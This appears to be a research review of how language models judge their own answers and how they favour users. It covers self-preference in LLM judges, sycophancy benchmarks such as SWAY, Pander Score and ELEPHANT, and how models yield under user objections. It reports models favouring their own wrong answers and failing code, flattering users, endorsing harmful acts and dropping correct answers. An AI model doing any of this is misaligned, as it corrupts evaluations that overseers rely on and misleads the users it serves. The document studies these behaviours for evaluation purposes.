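Roytburg and colleagues tested this possibility by replacing the judge's answer. Suppose a judge answers a problem with 12, while a rival gives the correct answer, 15. When the judge compares the two, it gives its own answer 65% of its vote. The experimenters then replace the 12 with a wrong answer from a third model, and the judge compares that answer with the same 15. If it gives the substitute 60%, only the remaining 5 points can be due to the first answer being its own, and the other 60 show that the judge is bad at this problem.

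For each question that the judge got wrong, the effect is

Δ = *s*(judge's own wrong answer) − *s*(another model's wrong answer),

where *s* is the share of the vote that each answer receives against the same rival. When several other models also got the question wrong, Roytburg and colleagues use the average of *s* over their answers. They then average Δ over all such questions, which gives the surplus that the judge's own answers receive.

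They applied this test to the tasks and methods of four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, as well as *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which measures self-preference on open-ended tasks. Across 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons, only about 10% of the measured bias remained on average.

The average conceals large differences between judges. In this selection of results, the figures for the substitute follow by subtraction:

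| Judge | Task | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for the substitute | Surplus in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Open-ended instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
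| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B gave about a third of its vote to its own wrong answers on MMLU, and almost exactly the same share to other models' wrong answers when they were substituted for its own. The earlier method would have counted that whole third as bias. For Llama-3.3-70B, the substitution explains 42 of the 65 points, leaving 23 unexplained.

The surplus tends to be larger in stronger models. On MMLU, it rises steadily through the five Qwen2.5 models, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. The four Llama models follow the same pattern, from −12.6 to 23.3. On open-ended instructions, Qwen models with up to 3 billion parameters have no surplus, while the 32-billion model has one of 11.9 points. The pattern is less regular in mathematics, where all four Llama models have a negative surplus. Chen and colleagues found that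 stronger models favour their own mistakes more, and this finding still partly holds with the control.

### What the 10% figure means

Roytburg and colleagues describe their main result in different ways. The introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, which fits the conclusion's statement that 10.4% exceeds the control. The abstract instead links the 89.6% to the results that remain statistically significant, which would be a different finding. The abstract also says that 51% of results remain significant, while the introduction says that 50% do not. In the paper's main table, 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task (52%) remain significant at the 5% level.

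The text and the table also give different figures for Llama-3.1-8B on open-ended instructions. According to the text, its bias fell from 49% to 3.2%, but the table gives 39.1% and 6.8%. The table is the better source because its figures fit the paper's separate results for each rival, which start between 38.8% and 41.5% and end between 5.2% and 14.8%.

When the table's 54 rows are weighted equally, the average bias falls from 39.5% to a surplus of 2.9 points, so about 7% of it remains. This average includes judges that gave substitutes a larger share of the vote than their own answers. Without the four rows on news summaries, where that difference was largest, about 12% remains. The "10%" is therefore a rough average over a particular set of tests, and multiplying another judge's score by 0.1 does not give its true bias. On MMLU, for example, Llama-3.3-70B keeps 36% of its measured bias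 and Llama-3.1-8B keeps less than 1%.

The result is still a serious problem for the earlier evidence. Nearly half of the apparent biases were no longer distinguishable from zero, or had reversed, once the judge could vote for another model's mistake. The average bias in the blind test by Chae and colleagues was also no longer distinguishable from zero after an adjustment for quality.

### How well the substitutes match

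The test works only if the substitute is as bad as the answer it replaces. Roytburg and colleagues match answers by outcome, meaning both lost to the same rival, but one may have lost more badly than the other. If the substitute is better, the judge may reasonably give it more of the vote, and the test will understate some of the favouritism, whereas a worse substitute will make the test overstate it.

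The news summaries probably have this problem. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer than GPT-4. If their losing summaries were better than GPT-4's, GPT-4's surplus of −17.8 could reflect good judgement, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 undervalues its own work.

Roytburg and colleagues ran several checks. Judges and their substitutes had similar overall success rates, with a correlation of 0.85. Leaving out substitutes from the judge's own model family changed little. In a stricter version of the test, they kept only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. A judge that answered 12 is then shown 12 both times, and only the explanation differs.

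Llama-3.3-70B still had a surplus of 13.5 points in this version, averaged over mathematics, MMLU and programming. Qwen2.5-32B had 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B had 7.9. This is the study's best evidence that some judges favour their own answers, because a shared mistake no longer explains the difference. But a judge might still prefer its own explanation because it is more familiar, or because it is better.

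This check supports the general pattern, but not precise values for each model. According to the text, two models' results changed sign between methods of choosing substitutes, but the table shows four. The same table gives Gemma-2-27B an average of −6.8 points with all substitutes, although its surplus is positive on all three tasks in the main table.

Strong models, the judges that matter most, also make few mistakes, so there is little data on them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's surplus of 20.0 points comes from 20 wrong answers. Llama-3.3-70B's average of −3.8 comes from 50 wrong answers, and its results against individual rivals range from −31.7 to +15.7.

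For the open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues followed *Beyond the Surface* in using a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to decide which answer was better. Any two of these models agreed fairly well, scoring 0.60 to 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But models can agree because they favour the same style. *Beyond the Surface* acknowledges that stronger models might provide a better standard, and that these three may have other biases.

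The surplus was more persistent on the open-ended tasks than in mathematics. Models may favour themselves more when quality is a matter of taste, as the label experiments also suggested. Or the panel may sometimes have marked down a good answer that the judge was right to vote for. MMLU is a useful exception because its surplus is large and its answers have an objective standard.

Roytburg and colleagues also compared the judges' uncertainty using entropy, which is highest when a vote is split 50–50 and zero when it is certain. Entropy was similar whether a judge was voting on its own wrong answer or on a substitute, and they take this as a sign that uncertainty rather than favouritism drives the votes. The argument is weak, because a 70–30 split has the same entropy as a 30–70 split. A judge could strongly favour itself, giving its own answer 70% and the substitute 30%, and the entropy would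 be the same for both.

### Whether reasoning removes the bias

Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before voting, and that judges trained to reason at length did so least often. Roytburg and colleagues tested ordinary models that explained their thinking step by step before voting, and called the results inconsistent.

Their tables are somewhat more favourable to reasoning than that suggests. The surplus was lower with reasoning in 11 of 15 combinations of judge and task, including all five judges on MMLU. Llama-3.3-70B's surplus on MMLU fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points, even though its total vote for its own wrong answers rose slightly. In mathematics, however, Qwen2.5-14B's surplus rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points. The runs with and without reasoning cover different numbers of wrong answers, so the changes may partly reflect which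 questions were included.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on an instruction-following test. The evidence so far does not justify relying on reasoning to remove the bias.

### Newer judges

The judges in Roytburg and colleagues' study date from before 2026, and many are small. The surplus tended to grow with a model's ability, so it could be larger in current models. Nobody appears to have run the substitute test on current models, but two other studies of more recent models use related controls.

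Pombal and colleagues had twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decide whether a piece of code would pass each of a set of tests. They knew the right verdicts, because they could run the code. For each judge, they calculated

(share of its own failures that it marks as passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it marks as passes).

A judge that is equally lenient with everyone scores 1. GPT-5 scored 20.2, GPT-OSS-120B scored 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.8. Two of the twelve judges scored slightly below 1. On a set of simple instructions, such as writing without commas, most judges scored only a little above 1, and GPT-5's score of 1.5 was consistent with no bias.

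GPT-5's verdicts on code were correct 97% of the time, so it rarely passed other models' failures. Its score of 20 is therefore a ratio with a very small denominator, and such ratios can easily become large. For example, it would score 20 if it wrongly passed 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own.

GPT-5's failures are also probably harder to spot than those of weaker models, because it fails mainly on hard tests while they fail easy ones too. Pombal and colleagues state that the bias remains after controlling for difficulty. But unlike the substitute test, their ratio does not pair failures on the same question, so some of GPT-5's score may come from mistakes that it could not have recognised in any model's code.

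Ansari and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. Their main measure is

(average rank that the other seven judges give an answer) − (rank that its own model gives it).

If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the result is +2. All eight models had a positive result, with an average of +1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The average was +1.26 when the judges ranked the answers on overall quality, without scoring criteria.

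| Judge | Places higher than other judges' ranking | Points above other judges' score (0–5) | Competitors ranked below its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The three measures can contradict each other. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than other judges did, but ranked them above nearly all the competing answers. This can happen when a judge is strict with every answer but slightly less strict with its own. Ranks avoid this problem because they depend only on how a judge orders the answers.

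The fixed answer prevents a good writer from looking biased just because it wins often. The same models took part in 200 simulated consultations with patients, and the judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. As the conversations grew longer, Qwen 3.5 122B fell from best of the eight to worst in the panel's ranking. The share of competitors it ranked below itself fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, but at every length it ranked its own conversations higher than the other judges did.

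However, each of the other judges also favours its own answer, so their rankings are not a neutral standard. Suppose Claude Opus 5 is impartial and correctly places its own answer first, but each of the other seven judges moves its own answer above Opus 5's. The others then place Opus 5's answer second, and Opus 5 gets a result of +1 without being biased. Its actual result was +0.97. The same effect can explain only part of GPT-5.6 Sol's +2.94, because each of the other judges has only one answer of its own to move up, or two if it also favours its family's other model.

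Even if a model does rank its own answers higher, the reason may not be that it wrote them. A model that believes a certain treatment is best will recommend it, and will then rank answers that recommend it more highly. Replacing the model's answer with another model's answer that makes the same recommendation would help to separate these explanations. Ansari and colleagues found that 2026 models rank their own answers more favourably than other models do, but they had not finished their blinded review by doctors, so it is not known whose rankings were more accurate.

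### Why a fixed action needs no substitute

Roytburg and colleagues' result does not refute the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues found in code ratings. Khullar and colleagues presented the same patch in a user turn and in an assistant turn, so it was equally hard to judge each time. A model's uncertainty about whether a patch works may make its rating easier to change, but it does not by itself explain why ratings rise on average when the patch moves to an assistant turn, or why they rise mainly for patches that the model wrote.

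The two studies also test different situations. Roytburg and colleagues' prompts present both answers as the work of unnamed assistants or as texts the user found, which resembles Khullar and colleagues' baseline. Roytburg and colleagues did not test implied authorship, the condition in which the bias appeared. A model can therefore be nearly impartial when it compares anonymous answers but too generous when a user asks it to check the patch it has just written.

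## Measuring whether a model favours the user

If the coding agent were sycophantic, it would side with the user even when the user was wrong. If the user insisted that a busy server caused the timeout, the agent would agree, even though the server was idle that night. If the user asked what it thought of a clumsy script they had written, it would praise the script. If the user mentioned that they had blamed a colleague for the failure in front of the whole team, it would tell them that anyone would have done the same.

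All three replies please the user, but they need different tests. The server's records show the correct answer to the first question, and a good programmer can judge the script, but no record shows how the user should have treated the colleague.

Early research dealt mostly with the first kind of reply. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred, and Sharma and colleagues then studied five assistants that matched users' views or copied their errors. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with a definition of sycophancy that became popular, the tendency to give responses that align with the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This definition covers the server example but not the colleague example.

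### One word for several behaviours

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and classifies the behaviours they cover in two ways. A model can favour the user's position or the user as a person, and it can do so openly or by subtler means such as tone and omission. Some papers cover more than one of these combinations.

| What the model favours | Open form | Papers | Subtle form | Papers |
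|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that can be checked | Contradicts a correct answer to match the user's error | 44 | Carries on without correcting the error | 11 |
| Opinions, values and interpretations | Adopts the user's view or moral stance | 30 | Selects or omits evidence to suit the user's view | 16 |
| The user's abilities and character | Praises the user or their work | 12 | Lowers its standards or defers to the user | 1 |
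| The user's feelings | Endorses an emotional reaction, warranted or not | 11 | Avoids feedback that might hurt | 5 |

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) adds the severity of the consequences as a dimension, which would distinguish praise for a weak poem from praise for a dangerous plan.

Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, they disagreed about what it is. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, so less than a fifth of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the behaviours. The reliability of the average over all 106 experts was 0.960, but averaging so many ratings gives a high figure even when individuals agree only weakly.

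The experts rated a model most sycophantic when it abandoned a correct answer after the user objected. They also rated unwarranted praise as sycophantic (1.74), but were close to neutral about deferential language (0.21). Whether the model was open or subtle made little difference to their ratings of behaviours that concern the user's position.

A model can do well on one kind of sycophancy test and badly on another. Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests how models respond to people seeking advice.

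Some evidence also suggests that the kinds of sycophancy differ inside a model. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three supposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that read only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the modes were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity from layer 14 onwards. That activity also reflects the situation the model has just read, so the result may partly be due to differences between the situations. Ye and colleagues cite a more direct test, in which researchers adjusted a model's tendency to agree and its tendency to praise independently of each other.

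A single score for sycophancy can therefore be misleading. A developer who trains a model to resist false claims has little reason to assume it will also stop flattering people.

### Changing the user's opinion and nothing else

Most tests of sycophancy change only what the user appears to believe or want. Suppose the coding agent checks 100 patches, 60 of which work, and judges them all correctly when the user expresses no opinion. It approves 90 when the user adds "I'm certain it works" to each request, and 45 when the user adds "I'm certain it doesn't work" instead.

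The patches are the same in each run, so apart from random variation, the changes in the agent's decisions come from the user's opinion. The agent approved 30 broken patches to agree with a confident user and rejected 15 working patches to agree with a doubtful user. Calculating these counts required both the neutral run and the right answers.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, use only the two runs in which the user expresses an opinion, so their measure also works where no right answer exists. They choose one answer as the reference and calculate

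S = log₁₀[(*p*₊ + τ) / (*p*₋ + τ)],

where *p*₊ is how often the model gives the reference answer when the user leans towards it, and *p*₋ is how often it does so when the user leans away. The constant τ, set at 0.000001, prevents division by zero. If the reference answer is "it works", the coding agent scores log₁₀(0.90/0.45), or 0.30. A score of 0 means that the user's opinion made no overall difference, and a score of 1 means that the model gave the reference answer ten times as often when the user leaned towards it.

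Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on 500 items from each of three datasets: forum posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly, pairs of answers to compare, and contested debate questions. They varied how certain the user sounded and whether the user phrased their opinion as a statement, a question or a command. The models had to reply with a single token, so the test didn't need another model to interpret the replies.

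On the forum posts, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, which gave the reference answer about 3.3 times as often when the user leaned towards it. Models generally favoured the user more when the user sounded more certain. Commands had the strongest effect, possibly in part because developers train models to follow instructions. On the debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned slightly against the user, with an average of −0.06.

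The ratio has two weaknesses. It depends on the choice of reference answer. If the reference in the patch example were "it doesn't work", the same agent would score log₁₀(0.55/0.10), or 0.74, instead of 0.30. The ratio also grows very large when *p*₋ is close to zero. In one condition with pairs of answers, Mistral scored 5.97. With 500 items, this is possible only if it never gave the reference answer when the user leaned away from it, and gave it about 93% of the time when the user leaned towards it. That behaviour is extreme, but the score is so high mostly because τ is so small. With τ at 0.001, the same replies would score 2.97. Mistral's average of 1.35 on that dataset includes the 5.97, so it's a poor guide to the model's typical behaviour.

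### Measuring partial agreement

A one-token reply can't show whether a model has partly shifted its answer towards the user's view. For example, an agent that is nearly sure a patch will fail might tell a hopeful user that the patch "may need some work", which understates the agent's doubt without endorsing the patch.

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure such movements in ordinary replies. They wrote 349 factual claims and had two models generate about 32 prompts for each, ranging from sceptical to credulous. Model judges then rated how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the claim by estimating what its writer would consider a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true. A price of 80 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.8.

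For each claim, they fit a line of the form

logit(*c*) = α + β × logit(*v*),

where *v* is the probability expressed in the prompt, *c* is the probability expressed in the reply, and logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)). The intercept α absorbs how plausible the model finds the claim in general. The slope β measures how far the reply moves when the user's apparent belief moves. The Pander Score is the average slope across claims, multiplied by 100.

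Botas and colleagues ran the test on 18 models, including the leading models of August 2026. They separately scored conversational prompts, in which the user asks about a claim, and instructions, in which the user assigns a task that assumes the claim is true.

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
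| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

Suppose a model would otherwise give a claim a 50% chance of being true, and the user's apparent belief in it rises from 20% to 80%. With a score of 28, the model's expressed belief rises from about 40% to 60%. With a score of 70, it rises from about 27% to 73%. If the model would otherwise give the claim only a 5% chance, a score of 28 means a rise from about 3% to 7%, which a reader might not notice.

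All 18 models scored higher on instructions. This is partly what users want, since someone preparing for a debate may reasonably ask for one-sided arguments. Botas and colleagues therefore kept only the instructions for which both judges were at least 90% certain that the truth mattered. For example, a doctor might say that a patient's symptoms clearly show no serious risk and ask for a report supporting discharge. The model can write the report and still point out that the premise looks doubtful. Coding agents mostly receive instructions, so a low conversational score gives limited reassurance about them.

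The ranking of models is more reliable than their scores. When Botas and colleagues rechecked a sample with different judges, no statistically significant ordering was reversed. But every model scored between 8 and 22 points higher in conversation on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Fable 5's score of 1 therefore probably combines a positive score on the first set with a negative score on the second, and it doesn't show that users' opinions never affect the model.

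| | SWAY | Pander Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | One token from a fixed choice | Ordinary text |
| Result | Ratio of how often the model gives an answer | Slope of expressed belief |
| Suited to | Questions with no agreed answer, including moral ones | Factual claims, including hedged replies |
| Main weakness | Extreme values and dependence on the reference answer | Dependence on model judges and prompt writers |

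Both tests use a single exchange, so they may understate the problem. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that three models changed more of their answers to match a wrong opinion when its test ran over several rounds instead of one. Both tests would also give a perfect score to a model that never changes its answers, even when the user has good evidence.

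### Taking the user's side in a conflict

A model can flatter someone while disagreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply relieves the user of responsibility, but a test of agreement would count it as independent because it contradicts the user's stated belief.

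*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, measures social sycophancy, which it defines as preserving the user's face to excess. Face is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for a person's desired self-image in a social interaction. The paper measures four forms of social sycophancy: validating the user's feelings, giving indirect advice, accepting the user's framing of the situation, and taking the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is.

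For each of the first three behaviours, the score is the share of the model's replies that show it minus the share of human replies that do. GPT-4o classified the replies, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the 11 models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They were indirect in 84%, compared with 21%, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. The human replies came from earlier studies of advice and from online forums, where people are often brief and blunt, so differences in style probably explain some of the gap.

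A second dataset contains 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers blamed the poster in every post in the dataset. The first three columns of the table below give the difference, in percentage points, between models' replies and human replies to these posts. The last column comes from a test described below the table.

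| Model | Validation | Indirectness | Framing | Takes both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 models | +50 | +57 | +34 | 48% |
| GPT-5 | +45 | +25 | +41 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | +76 | +87 | +34 | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +45 | +57 | +26 | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −1 | +31 | −21 | 15% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +51 | +44 | +40 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +43 | +28 | +40 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +71 | +81 | +50 | 62% |

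A model that excuses a poster might be applying different moral standards from Reddit's readers rather than favouring the user. To check this, Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to retell 1,591 conflicts, in which readers had sided with the poster, from the other person's point of view. They then asked the models for a one-word verdict on each version. A model with consistent standards should not clear both people. On average, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong in 48% of conflicts.

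A model that is lenient towards whoever tells the story could produce that figure without favouring the user in particular. Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the prompts in the third person, which removed the user from the conflict. The share of conflicts in which GPT-4o cleared both sides then fell from 40% to 35%, while for Llama-3.3-70B it rose from 67% to 68%. The verdicts therefore mostly reflected leniency towards the main character. Emotional validation depended much more on whether the person in the conflict was the user. The share of conflicts in which the model validated both sides fell from 69% to 29% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 4% for Llama-3.3-70B.

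In the 11 models' scores on general advice, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing are strongly correlated (about 0.9), but validation is only weakly correlated with either (about 0.1). These figures are rough, because there are only 11 models and several are from the same family, but they suggest that a warm model isn't necessarily evasive.

Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and September 2025, so the results don't cover 2026 models. Results may also depend on whether a user reaches a model through its public chat interface or its programming interface. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the two on ELEPHANT's forum posts and reports that they differ.

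### How affirmation changes what users accept

In a *Science* article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how such replies affect people. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed a user's actions. Four were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open-weight models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral.

When users asked for general advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the models endorsed it 48% more than people did. The models also endorsed the poster's action in 51% of forum posts where readers had blamed the poster, and the user's action in 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

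The headline figure, that models affirm users "49% more often than humans", appears to be in percentage points. It matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a relative increase over the forum baseline of 0% would be undefined. That baseline is 0% because the researchers chose posts that readers had condemned. The rates for general advice and harmful acts count only replies that clearly took a position. For harmful acts, the median model took a position on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so a rate of 47% means that it endorsed roughly one statement in ten.

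The article then reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being a person whom forum readers had blamed for a conflict, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model over eight turns. One version of the model was sycophantic, endorsing users about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the other was not. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, take steps to improve the situation or change their behaviour, on scales from 1 to 7.

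| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

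The figures are differences between the sycophantic and critical conditions, with 95% confidence intervals. In the live chat, sycophancy made people about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own lives. When Cheng and colleagues examined the messages participants wrote to the other person, 75% in the critical condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition.

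Neither a friendly tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to either judgement. Participants trusted advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but the advice influenced them just as much. Labelling advice as AI-written is therefore unlikely to protect people from its influence.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't separate the effects of flattery and criticism, and some of the difference may come from critical replies making people more willing to apologise. In the live chats, nobody could check who had been at fault. A participant who had done nothing wrong had little to repair, so the "sycophantic" reply could have been accurate for them. The experiments also measured what participants intended to do, not whether they actually apologised.

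Even so, this is good evidence that a model's verdict on a conflict can change how much responsibility a person accepts. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment on failures at work, where a user might have to decide whether their vague instructions caused a timeout.

### Where the tendency comes from

Developers often train models on preference data, which are pairs of replies labelled to show which one people, or a model standing in for them, preferred. If raters prefer flattering replies, the model learns to flatter. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of experts agreed that this kind of training is the primary cause of sycophancy.

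Cheng and colleagues' experiments support the first step. Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return to the model that had given them. *ELEPHANT* also reports an analysis of existing preference data. Among pairs of replies to 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones, and 58% were indirect, compared with 54%. In a second dataset of 10,000 pairs, the differences were in the same direction, at 1 percentage point for validation and 6 for indirectness.

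The differences between preferred and rejected replies are real but small, while models show the same behaviours more often than people do, by 50 points or more. Training could produce this gap by amplifying a small but consistent preference. That makes it harder to explain why models accept the user's framing far more often than people do, because accepting it was no more common in preferred replies than in rejected ones.

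Retraining Llama-3-8B gave similar results. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They labelled the less flattering reply as preferred wherever people had not been flattering. Validation on general advice fell from 59 points above the human rate to 12 below it. Training the model against accepting the user's framing barely changed that behaviour, which went from 30 points to 32. Preference training can therefore produce or remove some forms of sycophancy, but others probably have an additional cause.

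Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic, especially when users expressed vulnerability. Model size affects sycophancy less consistently than early work suggested, since ELEPHANT found no clear pattern with size among the Llama or Mistral models.

The evidence on whether personal context makes models more sycophantic is mixed. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for being too flattering. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI wrote that it had seen stored memories about a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so broadly. The subject of the conversation may matter more. Anthropic's study of about 38,000 conversations, summarised by Ye and colleagues, found sycophancy in 9% of requests for guidance overall and in 25% of those about relationships.

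### When agreeing with the user is reasonable

A user's opinion can also be evidence. If the person who maintains the server says it was down at midnight, the coding agent should take that seriously. A test that counted every change of mind as sycophancy would penalise the agent for doing so.

Atwell and colleagues proposed a definition of sycophancy in 2025 that allows for learning from the user. As Ye and colleagues describe it, a model is sycophantic to the extent that it moves towards the user's position more than a rational agent would on the same evidence. Suppose a model assigns a patch a 50% chance of working, and the user says that it works. If this user is four times as likely to say so about a working patch as about a broken one, the probability should rise to 80% by Bayes' rule. Moving to 80% is therefore rational, moving to 95% is sycophantic, and staying at 50% ignores useful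 information.

It is hard to decide how reliable the user is. Botas and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing claims about the wider world, on which an ordinary user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't. They also wrote the prompts to contain no new evidence, and removed any prompt in which a judge found some. The judges flagged only 0.6% and 1.5% of prompts, so it is mainly the choice of claims that keeps the user from having better information than the model. Reasonable updating is therefore a poor explanation for a score of 28 on these claims.

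Reasonable trust in the user's account is a better explanation for a model siding with the user when the user was there and the model was not. In ELEPHANT's paired conflicts, each version is one person's account of events, and a reader who hears only that account may reasonably side with the person giving it. A model may also reasonably side with the user about a failed patch, because the user may know things about the server, the data or the deadline that the model does not.

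An experimenter could vary the user's knowledge as well as their opinion. If the agent changes its judgement as much for a visitor who has never seen the server as for the engineer who runs it, it is responding to the opinion rather than the evidence behind it.

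## When the user says the model is wrong

A user can also object after the model has answered, and the model then has to choose between the two answers. Suppose the coding agent says that a bug is in the login code, and the user replies that it is in the database. Whether the agent should give up its diagnosis depends on who is right. Self-favouring would make it too slow to do so, and sycophancy would make it too quick.

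| | The model holds | The model yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Its first answer was right** | Sound defence | Right answer abandoned, the error that sycophancy predicts |
| **Its first answer was wrong** | Wrong answer defended, the error that self-favouring predicts | Sound correction |

The table assumes that the user is right whenever the model is wrong. If both are wrong, yielding only replaces one error with another.

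### Why the rate of yielding is not enough

Suppose three agents each diagnose 100 bugs and get 50 right. A user objects to every diagnosis and proposes the correct one whenever the agent is wrong. Each agent accepts the user's objection 40 times.

| Agent | Right diagnoses abandoned (out of 50) | Wrong diagnoses corrected (out of 50) | Correct at the end (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 35 | 80 |
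| B | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| C | 35 | 5 | 20 |

All three agents yield 40% of the time, but A has learned a lot from the user, B has learned nothing, and C has made both kinds of error many times.

More generally, let *a* be the share of challenged answers that were right, *c* the rate at which the model abandons right answers, and *w* the rate at which it corrects wrong ones. Then

rate of yielding = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *w*,

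change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *w* − *a* × *c*.

The rate of yielding also depends on *a*, so a model that makes more mistakes should yield more often. We can learn little from comparing two models' yielding rates unless their initial answers were right equally often.

Even *c* and *w* do not establish a bias. An agent may defend a wrong diagnosis because it cannot detect the mistake, or abandon a right one because it was close to guessing. The next two experiments therefore vary whether the model is shown its own answer and how the objection is presented.

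### Showing or hiding the model's first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, hid a model's first answer from it by deleting the answer from the conversation. This let them separate the influence of the model's own answer from that of an objection.

The experimenters asked models questions with two options, such as the latitude of a town, and calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the options. They then asked again, adding advice from a fictitious second language model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank, and the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as anything from 50% to 100%. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half the experimenters replaced it with "xx".

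The confidence errors below compare the model's final confidence in its first answer with the value Bayes' rule gives from the model's initial confidence and the adviser's accuracy. A positive error means overconfidence.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer after opposing advice, first answer hidden | 85.0% | 73.8% | 87.9% |
| Changed its answer after opposing advice, first answer shown | 39.2% | 39.2% | 83.8% |
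| Confidence error: first answer shown, no advice | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Confidence error: first answer hidden, opposing advice | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Confidence error: first answer shown, opposing advice | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

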